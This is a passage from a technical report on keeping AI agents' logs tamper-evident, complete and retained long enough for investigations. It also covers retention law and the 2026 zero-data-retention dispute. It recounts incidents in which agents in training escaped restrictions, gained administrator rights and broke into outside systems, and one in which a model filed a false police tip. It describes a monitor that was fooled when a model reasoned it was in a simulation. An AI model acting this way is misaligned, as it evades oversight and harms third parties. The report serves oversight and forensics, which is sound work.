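Anchors can be cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 anchors on a test network. From this they estimated that, at typical fees, an anchor would cost about 0.23 cents on a secondary network built on Ethereum and $6.89 on Ethereum itself. If the company with 200 agents anchored one root a minute for all of them, it would pay about $3.30 a day on the secondary network or nearly $10,000 a day on Ethereum. The number of records doesn't affect the price, because a root is always 32 bytes.

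With one anchor a minute, up to 6,000 of the company's newest records have no anchor yet. Shorter intervals reduce that number but raise the cost. The operator could also delay an anchor on purpose, so someone outside the company has to check that anchors arrive on time.

An anchor proves that a record existed no later than a given time. It doesn't prove when the event happened, or which agent acted first if several send their own anchors. If the operator loses every copy of the log, the anchor still proves that the log existed but reveals nothing about its contents.

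### Deleting on schedule without breaking the chain

Hash chains and retention periods seem to conflict. If a 30-day rule removes records 1 and 2 from the toy chain, record 3 still contains 29 as its previous hash, but no surviving record has that hash. A reviewer can't tell whether the retention rule removed the earlier records or somebody deleted them to hide something.

One solution is a signed checkpoint. Before deleting anything, the software writes a statement that it is about to remove records 1 and 2 under the 30-day rule, and that record 2 has the hash 29. It then signs, dates and anchors the statement. A reviewer can later start checking from 29 and confirm that record 3 follows from it.

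The other solution is to remove the content of old records but keep their hashes. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) applies this to a gateway that approves or refuses agents' tool calls. The gateway encrypts messages, arguments and results before storing them. Once a record passes its retention period, the software clears the encrypted content, marks the record as redacted and adds a record of the redaction to the chain. The chain still verifies because each record's hash covers a digest of the content, not the encrypted text. Investigators can still see that the gateway refused a call, but they can no longer read its arguments.

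Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, a term that more often means destroying the encryption key. Destroying the key also makes copies in backups unreadable, but it works only if nobody can recreate the key. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the software derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so they warn that deleting the event's key alone achieves nothing. But their formula derives the batch key from a master secret, so an operator that keeps the master secret could recreate the batch key too. Generating each batch key at random would avoid this.

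The remaining hash can also reveal short content. A phone number has so few possible values that a computer can hash them all and find the match. To prevent this, the software can mix a random value into the content before hashing it, and erase that value along with the content.

Hashes take up little space. The company with 200 agents writes 8.64 million records a day, and their hashes add up to 276 MB, or about 100 GB a year. A fifth of its 500 GB would hold a year of hashes, while the full records last only 14.5 days. An investigator could use the hashes to authenticate an old transcript found on a developer's laptop, but not to learn what an agent did in the spring.

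An overseer, such as a regulator or an outside auditor, must be able to distinguish authorised expiry from concealment. Anchors help because they prove a record's minimum age. If the operator anchored a record on 1 March and deleted it on 31 March, the record was at least 30 days old when deleted. The operator would need to explain a deletion statement for records with no anchor older than three days. The operator should also log changes to the retention rule. Otherwise, somebody could shorten the retention period to one day so that the software deletes yesterday's records in compliance with the rule.

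Who can delete logs also matters. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) stores logs on a separate device attached to the monitored machine. The machine can only add records, and the device accepts deletion commands only from an authenticated administrator. A similar arrangement for agents would let a harness add records to the log but not delete them.

Some content, such as a password that passed through a tool, must be deleted much sooner than the retention rule requires. Seyedkazemi Ardebili proposes a signed statement that the software removed a secret, without revealing the secret itself. After repairs to its rules, the software removed all 14 kinds of credential planted in a test and left nine harmless lookalikes unchanged. An overseer would still want to know how much text each redaction removed, since someone could use the same function to hide an embarrassing tool call.

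### Protecting records before an intruder reaches them

A tamper-evident log can show that records are missing, but it can't restore them. It can also fail its check when nobody has tampered with it, if the machine crashes before saving the latest tags. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the administrator then can't reliably tell the crash from an attack.

HARDLOG quickly moves records to a storage device where an attacker can't alter or delete them. Sending every record separately would be too slow. In tests, storage devices took in 41 to 78 times as much data per second in 1 MB pieces as in 512-byte ones. So the machine waits for all records so far to reach the device only before certain events, such as a program starting or changing its permissions. Records of more routine events, such as reading a file, get there within 15 milliseconds. Ordinary programs ran 6.3% slower on average with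 HARDLOG.

Fifteen milliseconds may be too long. Gandhi and colleagues found that even simple tampering took only about 5 milliseconds on their machine. Their system, OMNILOG, which was mentioned earlier and logs every system call, copies each record to memory that the operating system cannot access before letting the event go ahead. It moves the records to protected storage later. The average slowdown was 3.2% on Arm processors and 3.6% on x86.

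Nitro computes the tag inside the kernel as soon as an event occurs and replaces the key immediately, so an intruder who gains control a few milliseconds later cannot forge the record of the break-in. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro ran 10 to 25 times faster than earlier loggers in stress tests and 2 to 10 times faster with ordinary programs, and that it lost almost no records. One of those earlier systems, QuickLog2, used between 16% and 895% as much processor time as the program it was monitoring.

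Nitro needs no special hardware, but an intruder can destroy its records. OMNILOG preserves the records as long as the protected layer beneath the operating system is secure. The records are much more useful to an investigator than proof that somebody deleted them, so OMNILOG's approach seems better where the hardware supports it.

With an agent's tool calls, it is easier to get a record's hash off the machine before the log can be altered. A harness that already waits for each record to reach the disk before running the call could also wait for another machine to confirm that it has the record's hash. If the command then damaged the log, the hash would already be on the other machine, out of the command's reach. The company's 200 agents would send 100 hashes a second, or 3.2 KB a second. To preserve the content as well, the harnesses would have to send the full records, at 400 KB a second.

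### Recorders built for agents

Several systems from 2026 apply these methods to agents, but they record quite different things.

| Recorder | What it records | Where it runs | Measured cost | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Proposed action, policy checks, approval, execution, effects, sources, code version, delegation | Beside the agent | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | Model reasoning; actions that bypass it |
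| NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili) | Model and tool calls, with some file, network and approval events | Captures beside the agent; signs outside the agent's process | At most 62 uploads a second in a large test | About a third of the expected evidence |
| aiAuthZ (Kodathala) | Identity checks and decisions on tool calls | Separate machine | Up to 0.03 milliseconds per decision | Tools that don't use the gateway |
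| PunkGo (Zhang) | Actions that pass through its permission system | The user's own computer | Under 1.3 milliseconds per action | Protection from anyone with full control of the computer |

Agent Flight Recorder adds less overhead than its reported figures suggest. The paper describes the 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as additions, but its plain JSON log already took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. Most of the extra space went to additional fields, and the chain and tree together added only 36 bytes per event. Sealing each batch of 100 events took up to about 30 milliseconds, though a production system could do that in the background.

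NovaFabric recorded every model call and every call to tools that used a common protocol, but it scored only 0.652 for completeness across ten test scenarios because it doesn't yet capture some kinds of event. If its local storage fills up, it drops or summarises events rather than making the agent wait, so it could lose evidence when many events arrive at once.

aiAuthZ's main advantage is its use of a separate machine, since the agent has no credentials for it. But an agent can act without using the gateway. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in tools switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. By default the gateway only approves or refuses calls, so its log would record that it permitted a deletion but not whether the deletion succeeded.

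PunkGo handles about 400 actions a second. That would be enough for the company's usual 100 records a second, but not for a flood of 2,000 a second.

*A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) deals with the narrower problem of messages between agents that belong to different organisations. Its software selects records of an exchange, links them and signs the result, so that an investigator can check it later without access to either organisation's systems. The check took a median of 1.61 milliseconds for the test traces, and 30.85 milliseconds for a trace with 1,000 items. The software doesn't store the evidence, and it can't detect whether anything went missing before capture.

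All five share that last limitation in some form. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal. Seyedkazemi Ardebili adds that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it.

### Why a valid log can still be incomplete

A log can have integrity and still be incomplete, as the example of the unlogged deletion showed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short proof of this. Vendors and standards often present tamper-evident logs as audit trails, and a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, requires audit records of agents to be tamper-evident.

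Suppose a company states that a person approved every email its agent sent to outsiders in March. The log shows two emails, A and B, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third, C, without approval, which the harness left out of the log. The log would be identical in both cases, so a reviewer who reads only the log cannot determine whether the company's statement is true.

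Signatures, chains and anchors don't change this, because they are computed from the records in the log and so are also identical in both histories. The same is true of an audit log whose rules never covered the relevant event.

The proof assumes that the company may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent record-keepers are accurate. It applies whenever a violation could occur without changing any independent record. If all outgoing email had to pass through a gateway that another team runs, the gateway's log would contain C and the two histories would no longer look the same. Disproving the company's claim is easier than proving it, because a single email without approval is enough, provided that the log of approvals is complete.

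In an invented case from the same work, the agent's log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's log proves that a fourth email was sent but doesn't show who sent it.

It is tempting to answer doubts about completeness with stronger cryptography, and the proof is useful mainly because it rules that out. The reasoning is close to common sense, and a critic might say that nobody ever claimed otherwise.

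### Comparing the log with a second one

*Auditable Claims* cites an experiment that Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in full in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent, and then made aider's harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's own chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but a ledger kept outside the harness exposed every false record.

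The hash chain could not have detected the falsified records, because the harness altered them before computing the hashes. In the same study, SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, lost tool calls in 19 of 28 runs without any interference. For example, when the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

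Reading records carefully was a poor substitute for checking them against a second log. The AI reviewer that was best at distinguishing altered records from originals flagged 49% of the 115 records that each contained one alteration, and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

To build the outside ledger, one program between the harness and the model logs every request and reply, and another logs each process that starts and each file that changes. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's log to find omissions, which appear only in the ledger, and fabricated or changed entries, which appear only in the harness's log.

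In the fairest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before making 84 new runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but under the rules set beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Exemptions added later reduced these false alarms to one. False alarms may therefore be common when an operator first connects a new harness.

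The ledger needs both the record of model traffic and the process log. In another test, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the log received the result. The record of model traffic then contained the same false result, but the process log had the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. The ledger can't detect every change, because the last tool result of a run never goes back to the model and the ledger holds only its exit code. The runs also lasted seven minutes at most, and nobody has reported a similar test on agents that work for days.

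The operator could also rewrite the ledger, so somebody else needs a copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. This check is possible only while the provider still has its copies, which is often about 30 days, and it is never possible for a customer with zero data retention. The services that an agent calls could provide another independent record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes Notarized Agents, a proposal in which those services sign receipts for the calls they receive.

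Keeping a second log leaves less space for the first. The ledger has to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, and the researchers' version took 2.78 times as much. If the company with 200 agents kept both logs within its 500 GB, each would cover seven days at the lower ratio and less than four at the higher one, instead of the 14.5 days that the first log could cover alone.

The company doesn't have to keep both logs for long, though, if somebody compares them soon after each run. An outside party could sign a statement that the two logs matched and include the final hash of each, all in a few hundred bytes. Years after both logs had expired, the statement would still show that the transcript had included everything the second log had recorded.

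## Deciding how long to keep each kind of record

A signed statement that two logs matched can outlast both of them, but it can't tell an investigator what the agent did. For that, the records themselves have to survive until somebody looks for them. An operator can write the condition as a rule:

retention period > detection delay + time needed to impose a hold

A hold is an instruction that suspends scheduled deletion for records that may be evidence. If a company needs a week to put a hold into effect across all its systems and suppliers, a 30-day retention period leaves it 23 days to notice that something went wrong.

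The detection delay starts with the first relevant act, which may come long before the harm. In the earlier example, an instruction was planted in an agent's memory in March and followed in June, so the delay starts in March. Records kept by someone else also take longer to preserve, because their keeper has to learn of the incident before suspending deletion.

### How long the 2026 incidents took to find

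Three incidents from 2026 have public dates good enough to test the rule. The longest account, OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, begins on 8 May, when an agent in a training run couldn't open some Google Drive links that its task required. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages. It failed but left a file on the server. Other agents later used the server as a message board, gained administrator rights on it on 26 June, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The alert that led to the full response came on 19 July, 72 days after the first attempt.

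Both ends of that interval are debatable. The report's table of events lists an earlier file that agents wrote to the server on 20 April, 90 days before the alert. OpenAI's staff also saw parts of the problem before the alert. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced a scan of the internal network to an evaluation, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that somebody had taken over the server, and they shut it down and preserved its storage the same day. A strict count could therefore end the delay on 27 June, after 50 days. But the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the message board, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. For setting a retention period, 19 July seems the safer date, although the storage saved on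 5 July may be the reason anyone knows about the April file.

Anthropic took longer to find one of its own incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The search behind it covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that it should have included. Staff found the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The opening account in Anthropic's September assessment gives the months but not the days, so the delay could have been anywhere from 182 days (31 January to 1 August) to 242 days (1 January to 31 August).

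In the third incident, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks that it had made up for randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form. Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The delay was coincidentally the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on 9 October, without naming the organisations involved.

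The table shows whether the record of the first act would have survived under four retention periods, if a hold had taken a week.

| Incident | First act | Investigation began | Delay | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from the first attempt to get out | 8 May | 19 July | 72 days | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| OpenAI, from the first file | 20 April | 19 July | 90 days | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept |
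| Anthropic, fourth evaluation incident | January | August | 182–242 days | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |

"Lost" refers only to the record of the first act, and later evidence might survive. On 19 July, a 30-day log at OpenAI would have reached back to 19 June and covered the break-in at Hugging Face. If the hold had come a week later, the log would have reached back only to 26 June, the day the agents took administrator rights. In either case it would have lost the events of May, which help to explain those of July. The agents that set up a new message board in July used a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed.

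With a 180-day retention period, the January transcript would have been lost even if Anthropic had imposed a hold within minutes. A one-year period would have left at least 116 days to spare.

Three incidents from two companies are too few to estimate a typical delay. All three also happened during training or testing, when no customers were there to notice a mistake. A company whose agents serve paying customers might hear about one the same day. Still, the most common default retention period for model inputs and outputs, 30 days, would have been too short in all three cases.

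The police kept the only other record of the tip. Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was nine days after the discovery and 81 days after the tip. The police found the tip in their website's records, marked as spam. If the website had deleted spam after 30 days, they would have had to rely on Anthropic's account of what its model had sent.

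### Incidents that nobody finds

Known delays are probably shorter than real ones. Anthropic found the fourth incident and the police tip by searching stored transcripts. If a retention rule had deleted those transcripts first, neither incident would be in the table, and the average delay would look shorter.

A simple model shows how large this bias can be. Suppose a company finds incidents only by reading its logs, and would take 120 days on average to notice one if it kept the logs forever. Suppose too that the delays follow an exponential distribution, with many short delays and a few very long ones. With a 90-day retention period, the company would find 1 − e^(−90/120), or 53%, of its incidents, after an average delay of 39 days. Its managers would never see a delay longer than 90 days, and might well decide that 90 days of logs was more than enough. With a 365-day period, the same company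 would find 95% of its incidents, and the average delay would rise to 102 days. Its security team would look slower because it was now also finding incidents that took more than 90 days to notice.

Recent incidents add a second bias. An act from last month that will take a year to find isn't in anyone's figures yet.

Complaints from victims reduce the first bias, because they can reveal an incident after its records are gone. But the Philadelphia police couldn't complain about the tip they received, because it went to spam and they didn't know about it.

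An operator can test for the bias by keeping a random sample of runs for longer than the rest. The company with 200 agents completes about 86,400 runs a day. If it kept 1% of them for an extra year, and one run in 10,000 contained a certain kind of misconduct, the sample would hold about 30 examples from each year. If some of these were discovered only after the usual retention period had ended, the company would learn that the period was too short. A 1% sample would almost certainly miss a single serious incident.

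Old transcripts can also become more useful as search methods improve. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It filtered them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that remained. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. OpenAI also went back over millions of runs with newer methods. An unsuccessful search is therefore a weak reason to delete the records.

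### Comparison with ordinary intrusions

Dwell time is the security industry's term for how long an intruder is inside a network before anyone notices. Mandiant, a Google-owned incident-response firm, found a global median of 11 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2024. The median was 26 days when an outsider alerted the victim and 5 days when the attacker did, usually with a ransom demand.

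Half the cases take longer than the median, so 30 days may be too short even though those figures fall within it. The figures depend on when the count starts. OpenAI's delay was also 11 days if measured from 8 July, when agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server.

Spies stay in networks much longer than ransomware gangs do. In September 2025, Google's threat researchers described a campaign using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, in which intruders stayed for 393 days on average. In many cases, the victims' logs no longer went back far enough to show how the intruders got in. Victims would have needed logs from more than a year earlier, so even the longest retention period in the table would often have been too short. Misbehaving during a task and spying undetected are different problems, but an AI agent under an attacker's control could do both.

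### Finding incidents sooner

An operator can also satisfy the rule by shortening the detection delay. OpenAI now runs monitors that read models' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm the alarm is false within another 30 minutes. OpenAI believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

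Anthropic's tests are a reason not to rely on this alone. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But a second set of monitors, which review the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to the same conclusion.

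Better monitors should therefore lower the average delay in detecting incidents more than the longest one. The incidents they catch need only a few days of logs, but those they miss need a long retention period because they may not be found until there is an audit, a better search tool or a chance discovery. An operator that halves its average delay shouldn't automatically halve its retention period.

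### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping some logs from high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires a system's provider, broadly the company that develops it and puts its name on it, to keep the logs it controls. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26 puts a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

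These articles bind only the providers and deployers of high-risk systems. The Act's list includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and a separate category covers safety components of regulated products. An agent isn't high-risk simply because it is capable or has access to a company's databases. The company with 200 agents would have to keep six months of logs if the agents ranked job applications, but probably not if they wrote software.

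The phrase "under its control" limits the duty to keep logs. A model provider that stores nothing under a zero-retention contract has no logs to keep, so in practice the duty falls on whoever runs the harness. The Act separately requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but that documentation describes a system's design and can't show what an agent did on a particular day.

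The logging duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The six-month minimum may not apply to models that a company uses only internally. Building a system for one's own use can count as putting it into service, so internal use alone does not exempt it. But the Act excludes systems made solely for scientific research, and most research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. It covers some testing in real-world conditions, though the logging articles would still apply only to high-risk systems. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic all arose in training or testing, and none of the tasks was clearly a high-risk use. The minimum would therefore probably not have required either company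 to keep any of the records that revealed the incidents.

The six-month minimum can also be too short for the companies it does cover. A transcript from 31 January could expire on 31 July, and Anthropic didn't find its fourth incident until August. Article 19 also requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, which may be longer than six months, but a company that wants to limit its storage or legal exposure has a reason to keep logs only for the minimum period.

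ISO and IEC have drafted an international standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. Its published scope covers the capabilities that logging needs and a common model for the information in a log, but it doesn't mention a retention period either.

The United States seems to have no general federal rule on how long private companies must keep agents' logs, and the NIST catalogue of security controls leaves the period to each organisation. In August 2021, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to keep most kinds of log for 12 months in storage that staff could search at once, and for another 18 months in slower storage. It asked them to keep full copies of network traffic, which take up far more space, for only 72 hours. These periods are a useful precedent for agents because they are much shorter for bulky, sensitive material than for routine event logs.

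### Reasons to delete sooner

Keeping transcripts for longer means holding more of other people's emails, medical questions and source code. EU data protection law allows an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as the purpose for holding it requires. An operator could cite possible future investigations to justify almost any retention period, so one that does should be able to say which incidents it has in mind and why a less revealing record wouldn't be enough.

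Stored material can also help the next attacker. OpenAI's report gives an example from 19 July, when agents running a different model searched a readable part of the server's cache and found signing keys and code for forging access tokens that earlier agents had left there. The new agents used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had not chosen to keep this material as a log, but a transcript of the same break-in would contain much of the same information, so evidence of an attack has to be stored where agents can't read it.

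Courts can demand any records that exist. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. The order came in a copyright suit by The New York Times. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because it had never stored their data.

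Some customers cannot accept anyone else storing their data, even briefly. One example is a law firm with client files. Another is the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles. According to the same article, it declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the questions.

Cost is a weaker objection to keeping records longer than it seems, at least for text that a harness stores efficiently. The 2026 dispute over retention was mainly about privacy and trust.

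### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

Before June 2026, approved business customers could use Anthropic's strongest models under zero data retention. On 9 June, Anthropic ended this option for its new Mythos-class models, starting with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers the models. Anthropic already retained data from consumer and ordinary business plans, so the change affected only organisations that had opted out of retention.

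Anthropic argued that some misuse can't be seen in a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Each may look like an odd but harmless question, and the attack becomes obvious only when somebody compares them. Anthropic said the same of state-sponsored spying and data extortion, which may be spread over many innocent-looking requests.

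It also bars its staff from reading the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Customers who use the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud services keep the data within those services. A company can also turn retention on for one workspace and leave it off elsewhere.

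The DeepLearning.AI article reports that many businesses were unconvinced and declined to use Fable 5. It adds that content flagged under Anthropic's rules can be kept for up to two years, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the exact criteria for what counts as unsafe. A customer promised deletion after 30 days therefore can't easily predict which of its conversations will be kept longer. Anthropic conceded in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and that the company could lose business if competitors didn't follow.

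OpenAI did not follow, and announced in late summer that its most capable models would remain available with zero data retention to approved business customers. To deal with misuse spread across many requests, it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Software would scan data stored either on the customer's own servers or in encrypted form on OpenAI's servers, with keys that OpenAI says its staff don't have. OpenAI would receive a label for the type of activity but not the content.

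A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was softening its own rule. Under its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme, customers can keep the retained data in cloud storage they control, where automated systems monitor it, but the 30-day period stays. The programme was due to roll out in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for their own internal applications. The offer excludes the Mythos versions, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

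The two plans are now fairly similar. In both, the vendor's software can read the customer's data but the vendor's employees can't. The DeepLearning.AI article objects that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it", since the vendor's software has to decrypt the data to scan it. The article found few technical details and no independent audit for either plan. It also notes that neither company has said whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company.

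Both sides were arguing about misuse by customers. Keeping logs for 30 days may be enough to spot hundreds of variations on one prompt, but it is poorly suited to investigating agent incidents. It would have been too short for every incident in the table, unless something had flagged the conversation in time.

Where a record is stored also affects its value as evidence. A copy at the model provider is useful partly because the customer can't alter it, as when Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against the provider's stored calls. If the customer holds that copy as well as its own transcripts, the same administrator may be able to change both. The provider could reduce this problem by keeping a hash of each exchange, with a random value mixed in so that the text can't be guessed from the hash. The customer would keep the text, which an investigator could later check against the hash.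 Neither company has announced such a feature.

Customer-held storage seems clearly better for investigators than zero data retention, because the records exist for 30 days, the customer can choose to keep them longer, and a hold can preserve them. Under zero data retention, the operator's own log may be the only record of what the model received. An operator that has good reasons to insist on zero data retention should therefore keep better records, and keep them longer, than one whose provider has a copy.

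### A schedule for 200 agents

The company with 200 agents is better off setting a separate retention period for each kind of record. A single period would be either too short for investigators or too long for everyone else.

Its agents write 34.6 GB of records a day. Storing complete inputs as well, with repeated text kept only once, raises the total to about 48.6 GB a day. The table uses a storage price of 2 cents per GB a month, close to the list price of ordinary cloud storage.

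| Record | When | Space | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, open to investigators | Days 1–90 | 4,370 GB | $87 |
| The same transcripts, sealed | Days 91–365 | 13,353 GB | $267 |
| A random 1% of transcripts, sealed | Days 366–730 | 177 GB | $4 |
| Acts that changed something | Days 366–730 | 252 GB | $5 |
| Hashes of all records | Days 1–730 | 202 GB | $4 |
| Screenshots and network captures | Until overwritten | 500 GB | $10 |
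| Total | | 18,854 GB | $377 |

The total comes to less than $2 a month for each agent. If the harness saved every input whole instead of storing repeated text once, a year of transcripts alone would take about 637 TB and cost $12,700 a month. The company would then probably shorten its retention period to save money, even though it could change the storage format instead.

Besides storage, the company might pay a service 50 cents per GB to index its logs for searching, or about $730 a month here. But it would pay that charge only once for each record, however long it kept the record. Staff time to answer data requests and manage access could easily cost more than either storage or indexing.

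Sealing the transcripts is a compromise between privacy and the needs of an investigation. After 90 days, the company would encrypt them with a key that its engineers don't hold. It would open them only for a specific incident, and would log who opened them. After day 365, it would delete the transcripts and destroy the key, so the 1% sample would need its own key. The 90-day limit on open access is a judgement, and a company that handles medical records might seal everything after a week.

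Records of acts that changed something include deletions, payments, messages and writes to an agent's memory, along with any approvals. By the earlier estimate, they make up one record in 50. In the second year, an investigator could use them to establish what an agent had done and when, but usually not what it had read beforehand. Records of changes to model versions, permissions and retention rules also belong in this group and take up almost no space.

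Some customers will refuse to let the company keep their text for a year. The company could then delete complete transcripts after 90 days and keep only the acts and the hashes for the rest of the two years. The monthly cost would fall to about $110. For an incident like Anthropic's in January, the company would still know which systems its agent had changed but would have little chance of finding out why.

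The schedule works only if the other logs last as long as the transcripts. GitHub's record of code uploads may disappear after a week, and CloudTrail's standard history ends after 90 days. The company would have to copy those records into its own storage before they expire. Otherwise it would have a year of transcripts but no logs to check them against for most of that year.

It also needs spare room, because the retention periods are set in days and agents write more data per day when they are busy. A day at 20 times the normal rate would add about 920 GB, which would have overwritten the entire old 500 GB log but is only 5% of the new total.

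## Rehearsing an investigation and preserving records when a real one starts

The records a company has may differ from those its retention schedule calls for. To find out which records exist, the company with 200 agents can stage a harmless incident, wait, and then have people investigate it as if it were real.

### A drill with a planted act

In a drill, one employee has an agent do something harmless but recognisable. A useful version takes two runs. In the first, the agent reads a document and copies a note from it into its memory. In the second, a week later, the agent follows the note and starts a subagent, which posts a comment to a test repository on GitHub and deletes an empty virtual server on AWS. The comment contains a random string so that nobody later mistakes the drill for misconduct. The investigators then have to trace these actions to an instruction saved a week earlier,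 using records held by several companies.

The person who plants the test incident writes down exactly what happened and gives a colleague a hash of that account, so that any later change to it can be detected. Everyone then waits, ideally until just past a retention limit that worries the operator, such as eight days for GitHub's seven-day record of uploads or 31 days for logs with a 30-day default. A drill the next morning would test very little, because nearly every log goes back at least a day.

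When the time is up, people who had no part in the planting get the kind of clue found in a real complaint, for example that a test server vanished around the start of March. They don't get the random string, since searching for it would take them straight to the record. They then try to answer the same seven questions as in a real case.

Beforehand, somebody should predict the result from the retention settings. Suppose the company still has its old 14.5-day log, without the model's full input, and the other logs have their default periods: seven days for GitHub uploads, 90 for CloudTrail and 30 for the model provider, which is willing to share its copy. Counting from the day of the deletion, the prediction might be:

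| Question | 5 days later | 20 days later | 45 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Upload and deletion, each from at least two logs | Deletion from two logs, upload from the provider's copy | Deletion only |
| In what order? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which agent and model version? | Probably | Model only | No |
| On whose authority? | Yes | Partly | Only the account that deleted the server |
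| What did the model have in front of it? | Yes, from the provider | Yes, from the provider | No |
| Why did it choose the act? | Partly | Partly | No |
| Who was affected? | Yes | Yes | The server's owner only |

By day 24, the provider would also have deleted its copy of the first run, and with it the origin of the note.

Each answer is marked right, wrong or "can't tell". A wrong answer should lose more points than "can't tell", because a confident mistake in a real investigation can lead investigators to pursue the wrong person. Investigators who read only the subagent's transcript, for instance, might report that a human ordered the deletion. For each "can't tell", the planter then works out why the investigators couldn't answer. If the record existed and nobody found it, the company needs better search tools or more practice rather than more storage.

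A rehearsal is probably most useful when a prediction about which records will still exist turns out to be wrong. For example, if a record that should have lasted 30 days is gone after 20, some setting isn't doing what people think it does.

A drill can also measure how long a hold takes, so a company can replace the one-week guess in the earlier table of incidents with a real figure. The investigators ask every team to suspend deletion of one day's records, wait until the clean-up has run, and check whether the records are still there.

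Even after ten drills without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 drills in a row without a failure. Running that many full drills is impractical, but a script can make a marked tool call every day through each route that agents use and check an hour later that the record arrived. This tests only whether records get written, so occasional drills with people are still necessary.

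### Routine checks for missing records

The most valuable routine check compares the harness's list of tool calls with the logs of the services that received them. If one record in 50 is of an action that changes something, as estimated earlier, the company's agents take about 173,000 such actions a day. Software can match these by request identifier, or by account, time and type of action where a service returns no identifier. If an action appears only in the service's log, the harness probably failed to record it. If it appears only in the harness's log, the entry may be forged, the request may have failed, or the service may not log that type of event by default.

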